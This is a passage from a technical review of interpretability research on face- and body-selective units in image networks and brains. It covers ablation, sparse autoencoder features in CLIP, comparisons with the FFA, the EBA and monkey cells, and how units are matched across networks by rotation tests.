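This can be reconciled with the results of Prince and colleagues, because they switched off whole groups of units and compared the effects on different labels, whereas Lado and Dobs compared individual filters. Switching off a group can have a large effect even when switching off any one of its members does not. Suppose two filters each give 2 for a face, and a later unit detects a face whenever their sum is above 1. If only one filter is switched off, the sum is still 2 and the later unit still detects the face, so a researcher who tested the filters one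 at a time would conclude that neither was needed. If both are switched off, the sum is 0 and the later unit no longer detects the face.

Retraining can also hide a filter's importance. If Prince and colleagues had retrained their classifier after each ablation, it might have learned to use the remaining units and recovered much of its accuracy. That would have shown that the remaining units also carried the information, but not whether the original classifier had depended on the ablated ones.

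### Blond hair and other features in CLIP

Features from a sparse autoencoder should allow more precise interventions than units or filters, since each is meant to represent one thing. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested this on celebrity portraits in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They suspected that hair colour influenced whether CLIP classified a person as male or female, and divided the portraits into four groups by gender and hair colour. In the worst group, presumably blond men, CLIP was 77.78% accurate.

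The researchers looked for features with a higher average activation for blond people than for everyone else, and set them to zero. In the two best layers, this raised accuracy in the worst group to 81.11% and overall accuracy by about one point. Switching off units chosen in the same way did not change the worst group's accuracy in those layers.

This is causal evidence that CLIP's gender classification depended partly on features that respond to blond hair. But the gain is small. If the test used 180 portraits per group, which would fit the published percentages, the improvement is six more correct answers. The worst group also improved in the other ten layers, though all 12 results come from the same portraits.

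Joseph and colleagues also steered features one at a time, by fixing each one's activation at a high value in every patch of the picture. They checked which of 5,000 words CLIP matched to the picture. In one late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features had a strong, focused effect. About 100 of these made CLIP choose a single word almost regardless of the picture, and one always produced "dragon". Other features had little effect or spread it over hundreds of words. The researchers suggest that some of these may work only in combination with others, so that steering one alone pushes the activations too far from what the network normally produces.

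They count it in favour of SAEs that steering features reached about 550 of the words and steering units reached about 50. But they sampled a quarter of each, and the SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had units, so the units reached more words relative to their number.

Ablating an SAE feature can also fail to remove the information the feature seems to represent. In the earlier example of absorption, a large dictionary used a "footballer" feature for footballers, and the general "person" feature stayed at zero. Switching off "person" would then make no difference to a photograph of a footballer, even if the network depended heavily on information about people in that photograph, because the "footballer" feature carries that information.

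### Checking that the feature really changed

The simplest way to switch off an SAE feature is to set it to zero and give the network the SAE's rebuilt activations. But the rebuilt activations already contain errors, which could affect the network's answer by themselves. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid this by keeping the original activations and changing only the contribution of one feature:

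h_new = h + (γ − 1)zd,

where z is the feature's activation and d its direction. With γ = 0 the feature is off, with γ = 1 nothing changes, and with γ = 2 its contribution doubles.

In the earlier example of a patch showing fingers, the activations were (3, 4.5), and the hand feature had an activation of 5.4 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Switching the feature off subtracts 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32) and leaves (−0.24, 0.18), the part of the activations that the SAE did not rebuild. Using the SAE's own output would have left (0, 0) and lost that part too.

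*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) strengthens the SAE's active features to improve CLIP's classifications. It reports that this can reduce accuracy when the SAE reconstructs a set of pictures poorly, so its method leaves CLIP unchanged in those cases.

Gu and colleagues turn the changed activations back into a picture to show what a feature does. One feature was most active for birds with pale tail feathers, but it might have represented the tail's position or whether the bird was flying. Raising it made the tail whiter, which suggests that it represents colour. Their examples are birds, cars and everyday objects, but the same method could show whether raising a "white shirt" feature whitens the cloth or adds a torso.

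They also measured whether the target feature moved in the intended direction. It did so in only 64.4% of cases for features of single patches, and in 87.0% for features of the whole picture, which they changed indirectly through combinations of patch features. If an intervention doesn't change the output, the feature may be irrelevant, or it may not have changed as planned.

Researchers can also change the picture and measure how the feature responds. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, estimated which patches of a picture cause a CLIP feature to activate. To test the estimates, they started with a blank picture and restored the patches in order of estimated importance. The feature's activation recovered faster than when they started with the patches where it had been most active.

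Several of their examples involve faces. A feature for roaring faces depended on eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Another, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but the combination of spilled pills and a frowning face caused that activation. These experiments identify what a feature depends on. Showing whether the feature affects anything else in CLIP still requires changing the feature itself.

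### When the damage has another cause

Even a large drop in performance after an ablation may have little to do with the missing information. Unit A from the section on localizers averaged 3.0 for faces and 2.5 for objects, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Setting it to zero puts it five standard deviations below its average for objects. Later layers have probably never received such a value from this unit, so they may make mistakes about both faces and objects.

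Setting the unit to 2.75, the average over both groups, would be gentler. Every picture would then give the same value, so the unit could no longer help to distinguish faces from objects, but the value itself would be ordinary. A direction can be treated the same way:

h_new = h − (h · v − m)v,

where m is the average of h · v over many pictures. In the six-picture table above, the average sum is 2, so the face from the front becomes (2.5, −0.5) instead of (1.5, −1.5). The second unit is still negative, which may be impossible in the real network, but it is closer to its normal range.

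Setting a unit to zero is less of a problem if the unit is often inactive anyway, like unit B in the same section. Many of the units that Prince and colleagues switched off were probably often at zero already, since they were switched off after the step that replaces negative activations with zero. But Prince and colleagues switched off face units in seven layers at once, and that combination may never occur when the network is given a picture of a dog.

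Testing performance on other tasks helps to detect such general damage. Joseph and colleagues switched off 495 features that respond to writing in pictures. Such writing can mislead CLIP, as the word "iPod" did in the meerkat example. With the features off, accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on one set of pictures with misleading words and fell by only 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so switching them off affected the use of writing much more than general recognition.

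For bodies, a similarly focused test could have the network distinguish sitting from standing people. If switching off the body units lowered accuracy by 30 points on posture but only 2 on faces and 2 on bicycles, that would be good evidence that the network used them for bodies. The same 30-point drop would be almost no evidence of this if accuracy also fell by 28 points on faces and 29 on bicycles.

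## Do these units respond to faces and bodies, or to visual features that accompany them?

Switching off a group of body units can show that a network uses them, but not what they respond to. If a network recognised people by their bare arms, switching off its units for bare arms would harm that recognition, just as switching off body units would in a network that relied on bodies.

An image network receives only pixels, so in one sense all its units respond to visual features. The question here is whether a unit keeps responding to the thing in its label when that thing looks different, or responds to a simpler feature that usually accompanies it. A face unit would respond to faces in profile, in shadow and perhaps on dogs, but not to a clock. A unit for a round, pale outline would respond to that outline whether or not a face was there. Many units probably fall between the two.

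### Different units with the same label

Here are three invented units:

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Human body | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| House | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog's face | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 9 |

A localizer with only the first four kinds of picture would label all three "face-selective", although A responds to faces in general, B only to human faces, and C to round things with marks on them. Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that infinitely many response profiles satisfy the usual definition. They warn that people tend to assume a unit with this label works like the brain's face areas.

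The same problem arises with the brain's own areas. In *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024) analyzed brain scans of three people who had viewed pictures of 720 kinds of thing. In a face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus, nine face concepts produced a much stronger average response than nine object concepts, as expected. But when the researchers ranked all 720 by response, the responses declined gradually, with no step between faces and everything else. The top ten included animals and body parts as well as some faces.

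The missing step in the ranking is weak evidence, because a handful of face concepts among 720 would hardly form a visible group even if they all ranked near the top. The animals and body parts in the top ten are harder to explain if the region responds only to faces. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that it responds to whatever matters for behaviour such as social interaction, which is a third possibility besides the concept and the visual cue. We can't tell from the ranking which of the three is right, because faces, hands and animals also look alike in some ways.

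### What activates a monkey's face cells?

Electrodes in a monkey's brain can record single nerve cells or small groups of them, which are more closely comparable to a network's units than voxels are. In 2023 Vinken and colleagues tested whether the responses of macaque face cells depend on anything specific to faces. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes their data as responses at 449 recording sites to 1,379 pictures, 447 of faces and 932 of other things.

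*Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024) reports that Vinken's team fitted a linear model to the cells' responses to non-faces only, and that the model could then predict their responses to faces. If the cells responded only to faces, their weak responses to objects would be noise, and a model fitted to that noise could not predict responses to faces. So at least part of what activates these cells in a face also occurs in objects. Vinken's team concluded that the cells represent a "domain-general object space", meaning that the same visual dimensions describe faces and everything else.

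Other experiments that Lappe and colleagues review support the same conclusion. One group generated pictures that activated face cells as strongly as possible, and people did not rate these pictures as face-like. Another found that face cells responded to objects in which people see a face, and still responded after the researchers scrambled the pictures so that the face was no longer visible. But simple shape properties such as roundness explained only a small part of the cells' responses in Vinken's data. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reanalysed the recordings and found clusters of responses to faces, but also to keyboard keys, round objects and written characters.

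*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* disputes the domain-general view. The researchers described each picture by its activations in AlexNet's fc6 layer and estimated each cell's preferred axis, the direction in that space along which its response grew. The axes for faces and objects were uncorrelated, though they should have matched if the cells used one code for everything. The object axes all pointed towards the part of the space that contains faces, which would help with detecting a face. The face axes varied more from cell to cell.

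Timing explains some of the conflict. Just after a picture appeared, the axis for faces lined up with the axis for objects, consistent with Vinken's conclusion. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the face axis switched away from the object axis. A face cell may therefore use general visual features to detect a face and then a face-specific code to distinguish one face from another. A network like AlexNet computes each unit's activation once per picture, so its units could resemble at most one of these phases.

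### Body cells and the corkscrew

For body cells, the evidence for visual features is more direct. In *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*, Kalfas, Kumar and Vogels (2017) recorded single cells in an area of the macaque brain that fMRI had identified as body-selective. They measured each cell's response to 100 black silhouettes, then distorted the five that activated the cell most to make new shapes. They tested these along with random shapes and repeated the process for at least five rounds. On average, they tested each of the 77 cells in the analysis with 358 shapes.

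The search raised the median response to a cell's best shape from 33 to 73 spikes per second. But 55 volunteers rated only 40% of the best shapes as animal-like, even though they had been told that parts such as the head might be missing or exaggerated. For some cells, the search did move towards body-like shapes. It turned a corkscrew, for instance, into a shape with something like limbs. Still, Kalfas and colleagues conclude that knowledge of categories has only a slight influence on which shapes these cells prefer.

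They also predicted each cell's response from the activations of AlexNet and VGG-19, two image networks trained on ImageNet. The best layers accounted for a median of 77% of the variation that was not noise. A model based on the curvature and position of pieces of the outline accounted for about half. So the cells respond to combinations of shape that an ordinary image network also computes. The experiment used silhouettes, so it did not test whether the cells respond to skin, texture or colour.

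Lappe and colleagues reversed the direction of Vinken's test. They fitted models to the responses of body cells to a computer-generated macaque in many poses, then used these models to predict responses to photographs of objects. The predictions correlated significantly with the real responses at 93.7% of recording sites in one body area and 95.3% in another. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because a significant correlation can be weak and the team had chosen objects for which the models predicted especially high or low responses, which makes a correlation easier to find.

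For each object that strongly activated a site, the researchers looked for the most similar picture of the macaque, counting only the features that mattered to that site, and highlighted what the two pictures shared. Long parts of objects matched arms and shoulders, while others matched legs, tails, heads or torsos. Some stubby objects matched a crouching macaque with its limbs tucked in. At these sites, the label "arm-like shape" would predict the responses better than "body". A few objects caused strong responses without sharing visible features with any of the site's preferred bodies, so the list of features is incomplete.

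### A response where a face ought to be

All these experiments concern an object's own appearance. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, showed that an object's surroundings also affect how face cells respond. They recorded face cells in two macaques while shifting large photographs so that each part in turn fell on the small area of the visual field that the cells covered.

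The cells responded when a face was in that area, and also when an object hid the face or the person wore a mask, a basket or a paper bag over the head. The researchers then edited photographs so that the same object appeared twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. The cells responded more strongly to the copy above the body. When a face was clearly visible, adding a body did not change their response.

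When Arcaro and colleagues rotated headless bodies, the cells responded most strongly when the missing head would have fallen in the area they covered. This held for every orientation, so the cells were not simply responding to bodies below that area. No facial features were visible, which makes this look like a response to the concept of a face, but the cells also responded when the feet of a headless body fell there. The researchers suggest that the end of a body may be a cue that a face is likely, and they believe that the cells learn such regularities from a lifetime of seeing faces on bodies. In that case a face cell responds both to facial features and to things that make a face probable, so neither "concept" nor "feature" quite describes what it responds to.

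One study tested whether learning alone could link faces with bodies by showing AlexNet 240 pictures, including isolated faces and headless bodies. In the network's last layers, the activations for a face and a body were almost as similar as those for two bodies. An untrained AlexNet showed no such similarity. The overlap presumably arose because faces and bodies appear together in the training photographs. A high activation in a supposed face unit may therefore come from a person seen from behind, with no face visible. Localizers partly guard against this by requiring face units to respond less to bodies, but the bodies they use are isolated limbs on a plain background, which suggest a face much less strongly than a whole person facing away.

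### Predicting the FFA and EBA from matching units

If face units and the FFA respond to the same things, the units' activations should predict scans of the FFA. Prince and colleagues tested this with the units they had found in an AlexNet trained without labels. Using 1,000 photographs from the NSD, they fitted each voxel in a face area with a weighted sum of activations from face units only. They did the same for body areas with body units. No weight could be negative, and a penalty pushed most weights to zero.

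The ban on negative weights matters because face voxels and scene voxels tend to respond in opposite ways. An ordinary regression can predict a face voxel from scene units by giving them negative weights, since a photograph filled by a face contains little scenery. When Prince and colleagues used ordinary regression, units of every kind predicted every area reasonably well, but when they banned negative weights, the units that matched an area's category nearly always predicted it best.

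On 515 new photographs, the correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.58 for FFA-1, one of the two parts of the FFA, and 0.48 for the EBA. The predictions therefore account for about a third of the variation in FFA-1 and a quarter in the EBA, and some of the rest is measurement noise. The team also compared the predicted and measured differences in response for all 132,355 pairs of photographs, and found correlations of 0.47 for FFA-1 and 0.45 for the EBA.

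Some other sets of features predicted the responses less well. Selective units from an untrained network and two simple descriptions of image statistics were significantly worse in 31 of 33 comparisons. More surprisingly, a network trained to recognise 3,372 people was also significantly worse. Its correlation for FFA-1 was only 0.32, even though the researchers could use all its units. One possible reason is that a network trained only on faces is not trained to distinguish faces from things like dogs or plates, and such differences make up much of the variation across natural photographs.

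These results are good evidence that face units and the FFA respond to many of the same photographs, but weaker evidence that the units represent the concept of a face. In everyday photographs, faces appear with skin, hair, round outlines and bodies, so a unit that responded only to skin might also predict the FFA quite well.

### How far the units' responses differ from the brain's

Dipani and Ratan Murty used the same 515 photographs and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They ran a localizer on 35 trained networks (their results section counts 36). For each photograph, they compared the average activation of each network's face units with the average response of the FFA, and the average activation of its body units with the average response of the EBA. To make the comparison fair to the networks, they used the layer of each network that best matched the brain on a separate set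 of photographs.

To set a standard, they first compared people with one another. Scans are noisy, so even two identical brains would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this with

r_corrected = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between two sets of responses, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ measure how reliably each set repeats. Suppose the responses of two people's FFAs correlate at 0.7 and each has a reliability of 0.7. The corrected value is 0.7/0.7 = 1, which means that noise explains the whole difference. A network's activations repeat exactly, so its reliability is 1. If they correlate with one person's FFA at 0.5, the corrected value is 0.5/√0.7, or about 0.6.

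After this correction, the median correlation between people was 0.98 for the FFA and 0.99 for the EBA. These values are surprisingly high, since a localizer could pick out quite different voxels in different people. The FFA seems to respond to nearly the same things in everyone.

The networks fell well short of this. The median gap for body units was 0.33. The best network, a vision transformer trained on pictures and text, was 0.32 below the human standard for faces and 0.25 below it for bodies, which puts it at roughly 0.66 and 0.74. Different networks also disagreed with one another. In many cases, the FFA's responses were less similar to those of the face units than to those of a different brain area, such as the EBA. (The photographs may contribute to this, since most people in them have both a face and a body.)

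The gaps grew when the researchers compared differences between pairs of photographs. Even the best network was 0.43 below the human standard for faces and 0.62 below it for bodies. The gaps remained when the researchers used stricter or looser thresholds or a second localizer. They also remained when the researchers ignored the localizer and chose, for each voxel, the unit that followed it most closely on other photographs. The median gap in average responses was then still 0.22 for faces and 0.26 for bodies.

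Dipani and Ratan Murty then fitted encoding models, regressions that predict each voxel from a network's activations. They compared models that used all the units in a layer, all except the selective units, or only the selective units. Leaving out the selective units made little difference, while using them alone made the predictions substantially worse, so they were neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. The result was the same with sparse, non-negative weights.

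In the first test, the researchers left the network intact, removed units only from the regression and fitted it again. As with a retrained classifier, the result shows that other units carry similar information, but not that the network can do without its face units. In the second test, the regression had fewer inputs, which usually makes predictions worse, whatever the inputs are. The fall in performance would mean more if a regression on the same number of randomly chosen units predicted better.

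### Animal faces, bare limbs and moving bodies

A gap of 0.32 doesn't show what the units get wrong, so Dipani and Ratan Murty looked for photographs to which one person's brain and one network, a ResNet-50, responded very differently. They formed hypotheses from these photographs and tested them on the other seven people, ten other networks and new photographs, with 25 photographs of each kind per person. Some of the hypotheses failed, including one that the units and the EBA differ in how they respond to human and animal bodies.

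The one difference that held up for faces was that the networks' face units distinguished human faces from animal faces much more sharply than the FFA did. In the table at the start of this section, the FFA would be closer to unit A and the face units closer to unit B. "Face" therefore describes these units less well than it describes the FFA, but they aren't necessarily responding to a mere cue, because "human face" is also a concept.

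The body units were highly sensitive to whether limbs were visible, more so than the EBA. The researchers suspect that the units give too much weight to surface cues such as exposed skin. That is plausible, but a coat hides an arm's outline as well as its skin, so the units may instead respond to the shape of limbs, like the body cells that Lappe and colleagues recorded.

Van Dyck and Dobs found a similar difference in their 2026 study of hundreds of object categories. They tried to predict how selective the brain and the networks were for each category, using dimensions derived from people's judgements about objects. Some dimensions were semantic, describing what a thing is, and others were visual, describing what it looks like. A few mostly semantic dimensions explained selectivity in the brain, but explaining it in the networks took more dimensions, most of them visual. The researchers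 conclude that the visual cortex prioritizes categories that matter in people's lives, whereas networks prioritize categories that look distinctive.

The study is a conference abstract based on three people, and it predicts selectivity for whole categories, not responses to individual pictures. The two kinds of dimension are also hard to separate, since animals share aspects of their appearance as well as their way of living. Still, the study agrees with Marvi and colleagues' finding that visual similarity dominated the networks' components.

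However, a "semantic" area doesn't have to represent the plain concept "body". In *Probing the content of semantic representations in body-selective regions*, Yashiro, Sawayama and colleagues (2026) used captions to predict the EBA's responses to the NSD's 73,000 photographs. The highest predicted responses were for people with sports equipment, followed by people with vehicles or accessories. They then compared the measured responses with several properties of 100 photographs. The speed of movement implied by a photograph mattered most, followed by the number of people and the size of their bodies.

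By this account, a footballer in mid-kick should activate the EBA more than a man asleep on a bench, even though both have bodies. But footballers also have outstretched limbs and bare knees, so even in the brain, a response to implied movement might partly be a response to visible limbs. Predicting the EBA's activity from captions doesn't show that it represents meaning apart from appearance, because a caption such as "a man kicking a ball" also describes what the photograph looks like.

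### How both results can be right

Prince and colleagues and Dipani and Ratan Murty studied some of the same brain areas, with the same localizer and the same test photographs. Much of their disagreement comes from how they combined the units. Here is an invented FFA voxel with three face units:

| Picture | FFA voxel | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Average of the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
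| Dog's face | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A regression with sparse, positive weights can predict the voxel perfectly by giving unit 3 a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The average of the three units responds similarly to the dog's face and the bicycle, so it matches the voxel poorly. A network can therefore pass the test used by Prince and colleagues, which measured whether the face units included some that could be combined to predict brain responses, but fail Dipani and Ratan Murty's main comparison, which measured whether the face units as a group behaved like the FFA.

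They also used different standards of success. A correlation of 0.58 is high compared with what an untrained network or a face-recognition network achieved, but low compared with the near-perfect agreement between people. The two studies' correlations are not directly comparable, because only Dipani and Ratan Murty divided theirs by the reliability of the scans. Face units can also predict the FFA fairly well without being "sufficient" in the second study's sense, which required the best prediction.

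The second result matters more for locating faces in a network. Someone who runs a localizer on a new network has no brain scans to fit weights to, so they get only a list of units to average. That average is likely to respond too weakly to animal faces if they want to find faces of every kind. If they want only human faces, the same units may suit them better than the FFA would.

The monkey studies fit this picture better than they seem to at first. Monkey cells and network units both respond to visual features that faces or bodies share with other things, which helps explain why networks predict single cells so well. Cells and units can still differ in which features they combine and how strongly, and these differences accumulate on natural photographs.

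### Pictures that would separate a body from its cues

Everyday photographs rarely separate a body from its cues. As in the earlier example of bodies and streets, the remedy is to vary the two separately. Suppose a body unit gives these average activations, again invented, for four kinds of picture:

| | Skin-coloured surface | No skin-coloured surface |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Runner in shorts: 10 | Skier in a full suit: 4 |
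| No person | Beige leather armchair: 7 | Black armchair: 1 |

The effect of a person is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, or 7 − 4 = 3. The effect of skin colour is the average of the left column minus the average of the right column, or 8.5 − 2.5 = 6. The unit responds to people, but skin colour has twice the effect. A localizer that compared runners with black armchairs would have measured responses of 10 and 1 and classified the unit as a body unit.

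The test with covered and uncovered limbs resembles the top row alone. It can show that a unit depends on skin or limbs, but the bottom row is needed to show whether either is enough without a person. Bright leggings and greyscale images would help separate the effect of skin from that of limb shape, since both keep a leg's outline while leggings hide its skin and greyscale removes its colour. For the shapes that activate body cells in monkeys, the matching objects are corkscrews, branches and coat stands, with and without a coat.

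To test whether a unit responds to implied movement, one could compare its activation on images of a sprinter and a person standing still in the same clothes, and on images of a falling chair and an upright one. If activation were higher for both the sprinter and the falling chair, the unit would be responding to implied movement and not specifically to moving bodies.

Face units need a different set of contrasts. Animal faces, drawings and profiles test whether a unit still responds when a face's appearance changes. Clocks, plates and objects in which people see faces test whether it responds to things that only resemble a face. Arcaro's team used images in which the face was hidden but its surroundings were still visible. An image generator could produce thousands of such pairs by covering a person's head and leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. A face unit whose activation barely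 fell when a paper bag covered the head would be useful for finding people but not for finding faces.

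## How can a concept be matched across networks whose units have no fixed place?

Suppose a researcher has run all these tests on one unit and concluded that it responds to faces. A colleague then trains the same design from different starting weights and wants to find the face unit in the new network. The original unit's number doesn't show where to look, and the unit may have no exact counterpart. The colleague could repeat the whole search, or show both networks the same photographs and use the activations to work out which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other.

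### Swapping units and rotating them

Let x be the input to a layer, W its weights, b its constants and V the weights of the next layer. The layer's activations are h = max(0, Wx + b), and the next layer multiplies them by V. Now reorder the units with a permutation matrix P, and undo the reordering in the next layer's weights:

(VP⁻¹) max(0, PWx + Pb) = VP⁻¹P max(0, Wx + b) = Vh.

The result is the same for every picture, and a layer with 4,096 units has 4,096! possible orders, a number with about 13,000 digits.

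Order is the easier half of the problem, since a face unit still responds to faces wherever it sits in the list. Rotation is harder because it changes what each unit responds to. Take an invented layer with one face unit and one body unit. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with

new unit 1 = (face + body)/√2 and new unit 2 = (body − face)/√2.

| Photograph | Face unit | Body unit | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
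|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| Headless body | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Whole person | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 0 |
| House | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between the face and the headless body is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 on the old axes and √(0² + 5.7²) = 5.7 on the new ones. All the other distances also stay the same, and a probe can detect faces equally well from either version. But new unit 1 responds equally to the face and the headless body. A localizer would find a face unit and a body unit in the original layer, but only a mixed unit and a body unit in the rotated layer, with no face unit.

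### Why some axes are special

In many image networks, each layer ends with ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero. ReLU is elementwise, meaning that it acts on each unit separately, so these networks could not just as well have used the rotated axes. If they could have, it would be luck that one had a face unit.

Applying ReLU to the table leaves the original activations unchanged, since none is negative. In the rotated version, the face goes from (2.8, −2.8) to (2.8, 0), while the whole person stays at (5.7, 0). The face now looks like a whole person at half strength, and no later layer can recover the difference. Swapping the two units doesn't cause this loss, because ReLU applies the same function to every unit.

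ReLU can therefore lead training to favor some axes over others, but two training runs could still favor different ones. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that the favored axes must line up if two minimal networks both solve a sufficiently hard task and a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's activations into the other's. Intuitively, this is because a hard task has few solutions. It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary image networks, which usually have more units than they need and so may not be minimal.

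The argument also doesn't cover the main pathway of a transformer, the design behind language models and many recent image networks. Each block of a transformer reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. No ReLU acts on this vector. If you rotate the vector h with a matrix R, you can rotate whatever the blocks add to it and undo the rotation in the weights W that read from it, since (WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh. The output then stays the same, apart from some details of how the model rescales the vector. An elementwise step does act on the units inside the blocks, which are the ones Cammarata and Tigges's team studied in language models.

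### What each matching method ignores

The several methods for comparing two networks differ mainly in which differences between the networks they treat as unimportant. Let X be the table of activations for one network, with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for the other network. Most of the methods find the matrix M that brings XM as close as possible to Y. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) arranges these methods by how tightly they constrain M.

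Linear regression allows any M, so it can rotate, stretch and mix units. If the second network's face activations were a hundred times weaker than the first's, regression would multiply them by a hundred and the match would be perfect. It shows whether one network's activations contain the information needed to predict the other's, however weak those activations are.

Procrustes analysis restricts M to rotations and reflections (MᵀM = I), so it can't amplify a faint signal for faces. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between each pair of photographs in each network, then correlates the two lists of distances, so it doesn't need M. In the four-photograph example, making the face unit a hundred times weaker would reduce the RSA score from 1 to 0.5, because the face would be almost at the same point as the house.

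One-to-one matching is stricter because M may only reorder the units, so each unit is paired with exactly one other. Soft matching, from *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), extends this to networks of different sizes. If the networks have N₁ and N₂ units, each unit in the first splits a total weight of 1/N₁ among partners in the second, and each unit in the second must receive a total of exactly 1/N₂.

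The table shows how these methods would score the original layer against its rotated version.

| Method | What it ignores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Order, rotation, stretching | 1 |
| RSA | Order, rotation | 1 |
| Procrustes | Order, rotation | 1 |
| One-to-one matching | Order | 0.71 |
| Soft matching | Order, number of units | 0.71 |

The first three scores are perfect even though only one of the two layers has a face unit. This makes them unsuitable for deciding whether two networks share a face unit, but useful for finding the same information wherever it is.

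Soft matching has its own drawback when networks divide their units differently. If the first network has a face unit and a body unit, and the second has two face units and a body unit, then the first network's body unit has a weight of 1/2 but the second's has a weight of only 1/3. The remaining 1/6 has to be matched to a face unit. Real networks can differ this much. In Lu and Wang's comparison, training with language more than tripled the share of face-selective units in one layer. A low soft-matching score could therefore mean that two networks have the same kinds of unit in different proportions.

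### Rotating a network on purpose

A one-to-one score means little by itself, because in a layer with hundreds of units, at least one will usually correlate with a unit in the other network. A better test is to rotate one network's activations at random and see whether the score falls. The score shouldn't fall if the original axes are arbitrary.

Kapoor and colleagues did this for four image networks trained on ImageNet. They trained each design twice from different random weights, matched the units of corresponding layers one to one, then rotated one of the two and matched them again. To keep the calculation manageable, they used only the activation at the centre of the picture for each kind of unit. The ranges below run from the worst-matched layer to the best.

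| Network | Original axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

Rotation almost always lowered the score, so two training runs tend to learn some of the same units. But a rotated layer could still score 0.74. A correlation of 0.7 between a face unit in one network and some unit in another is therefore weaker evidence of a shared face unit than it may seem if no one has tried a rotation.

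The match was closest in early layers and weakened with depth. This makes face units harder to match, since units for objects and people tend to be deeper. The deeper layers of two networks also differed more on pictures unlike their training images, so a pairing of face units that works for photographs might fail for drawings.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, applied tests of this kind to brains as well. They call an axis privileged if it recurs across systems more than a rotated axis would. They found such axes shared between people, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same kind of input. Rotation-blind methods such as RSA can't detect these axes. The team also reports that privileged axes need fewer active units and less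 wiring to later stages than rotated ones. That could help explain why both brains and networks have face units instead of spreading faces evenly over all units.

In language models the effect is much smaller. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the rotation test on the residual streams of 12 models, using 627 sentences. They matched each unit in one model to the unit in another that correlated with it most, then measured the correlation again on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop is tiny, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

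They also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did far better than the original axes. Individual units of the residual stream therefore carry a little more shared meaning than random directions, but much less than well-chosen ones. De Varda and colleagues note that the original axes come much closer to the best possible ones in image networks and the sensory areas of the brain.

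This affects where to look for a person in a language model. Ferrando and colleagues found features for familiar and unfamiliar names, each a direction with weights on many units. The rotation test suggests that using directions was a sensible choice for the residual stream. De Varda's team did not test the single units inside the blocks, so the result does not count against them. A privileged axis can also have more than one meaning. For example, a unit that responded to both Michael Jordan and cheese would be privileged if other models kept developing the same combination.

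### Where the shared axes come from

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small networks to test whether good axes improve performance. The networks learned to sort tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten categories. Each network also had to make the units in one of its layers either match or avoid matching those of a reference network. For every layer the researchers tried, the networks that matched were more accurate, and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

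Srivastava's team takes this as support for the idea that privileged axes help with the task when the network has an elementwise step like ReLU. But the networks trained to avoid matching the reference may have been kept from good solutions altogether. The reference network had presumably learned something useful about the pictures, and soft matching, the team's measure, depends on the overall arrangement of the pictures as well as on single units. A third group, trained to match a rotated copy of the reference, would separate the two explanations, because the copy has the same arrangement of pictures on different axes.

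Kapoor and colleagues report that image networks gain nearly all of their similarity to one another during the first pass through the training pictures, long before their accuracy stops improving. This suggests that the similarity comes mostly from the pictures and the networks' design, and less from the finished solution to the task. The finding challenges the idea that networks become alike because a hard task has few solutions.

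In language models, by contrast, the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones was close to zero at the start and grew most in the later part of training. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since Kapoor's team tracked overall similarity and de Varda's tracked only the part that a rotation destroys. But no ReLU acts on the residual stream, so something else must cause its slight alignment with particular axes. De Varda's team suggests Adam, a common training procedure that adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately. Some of the alignment might also carry over from units inside the blocks.

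### Carrying a face direction into another network

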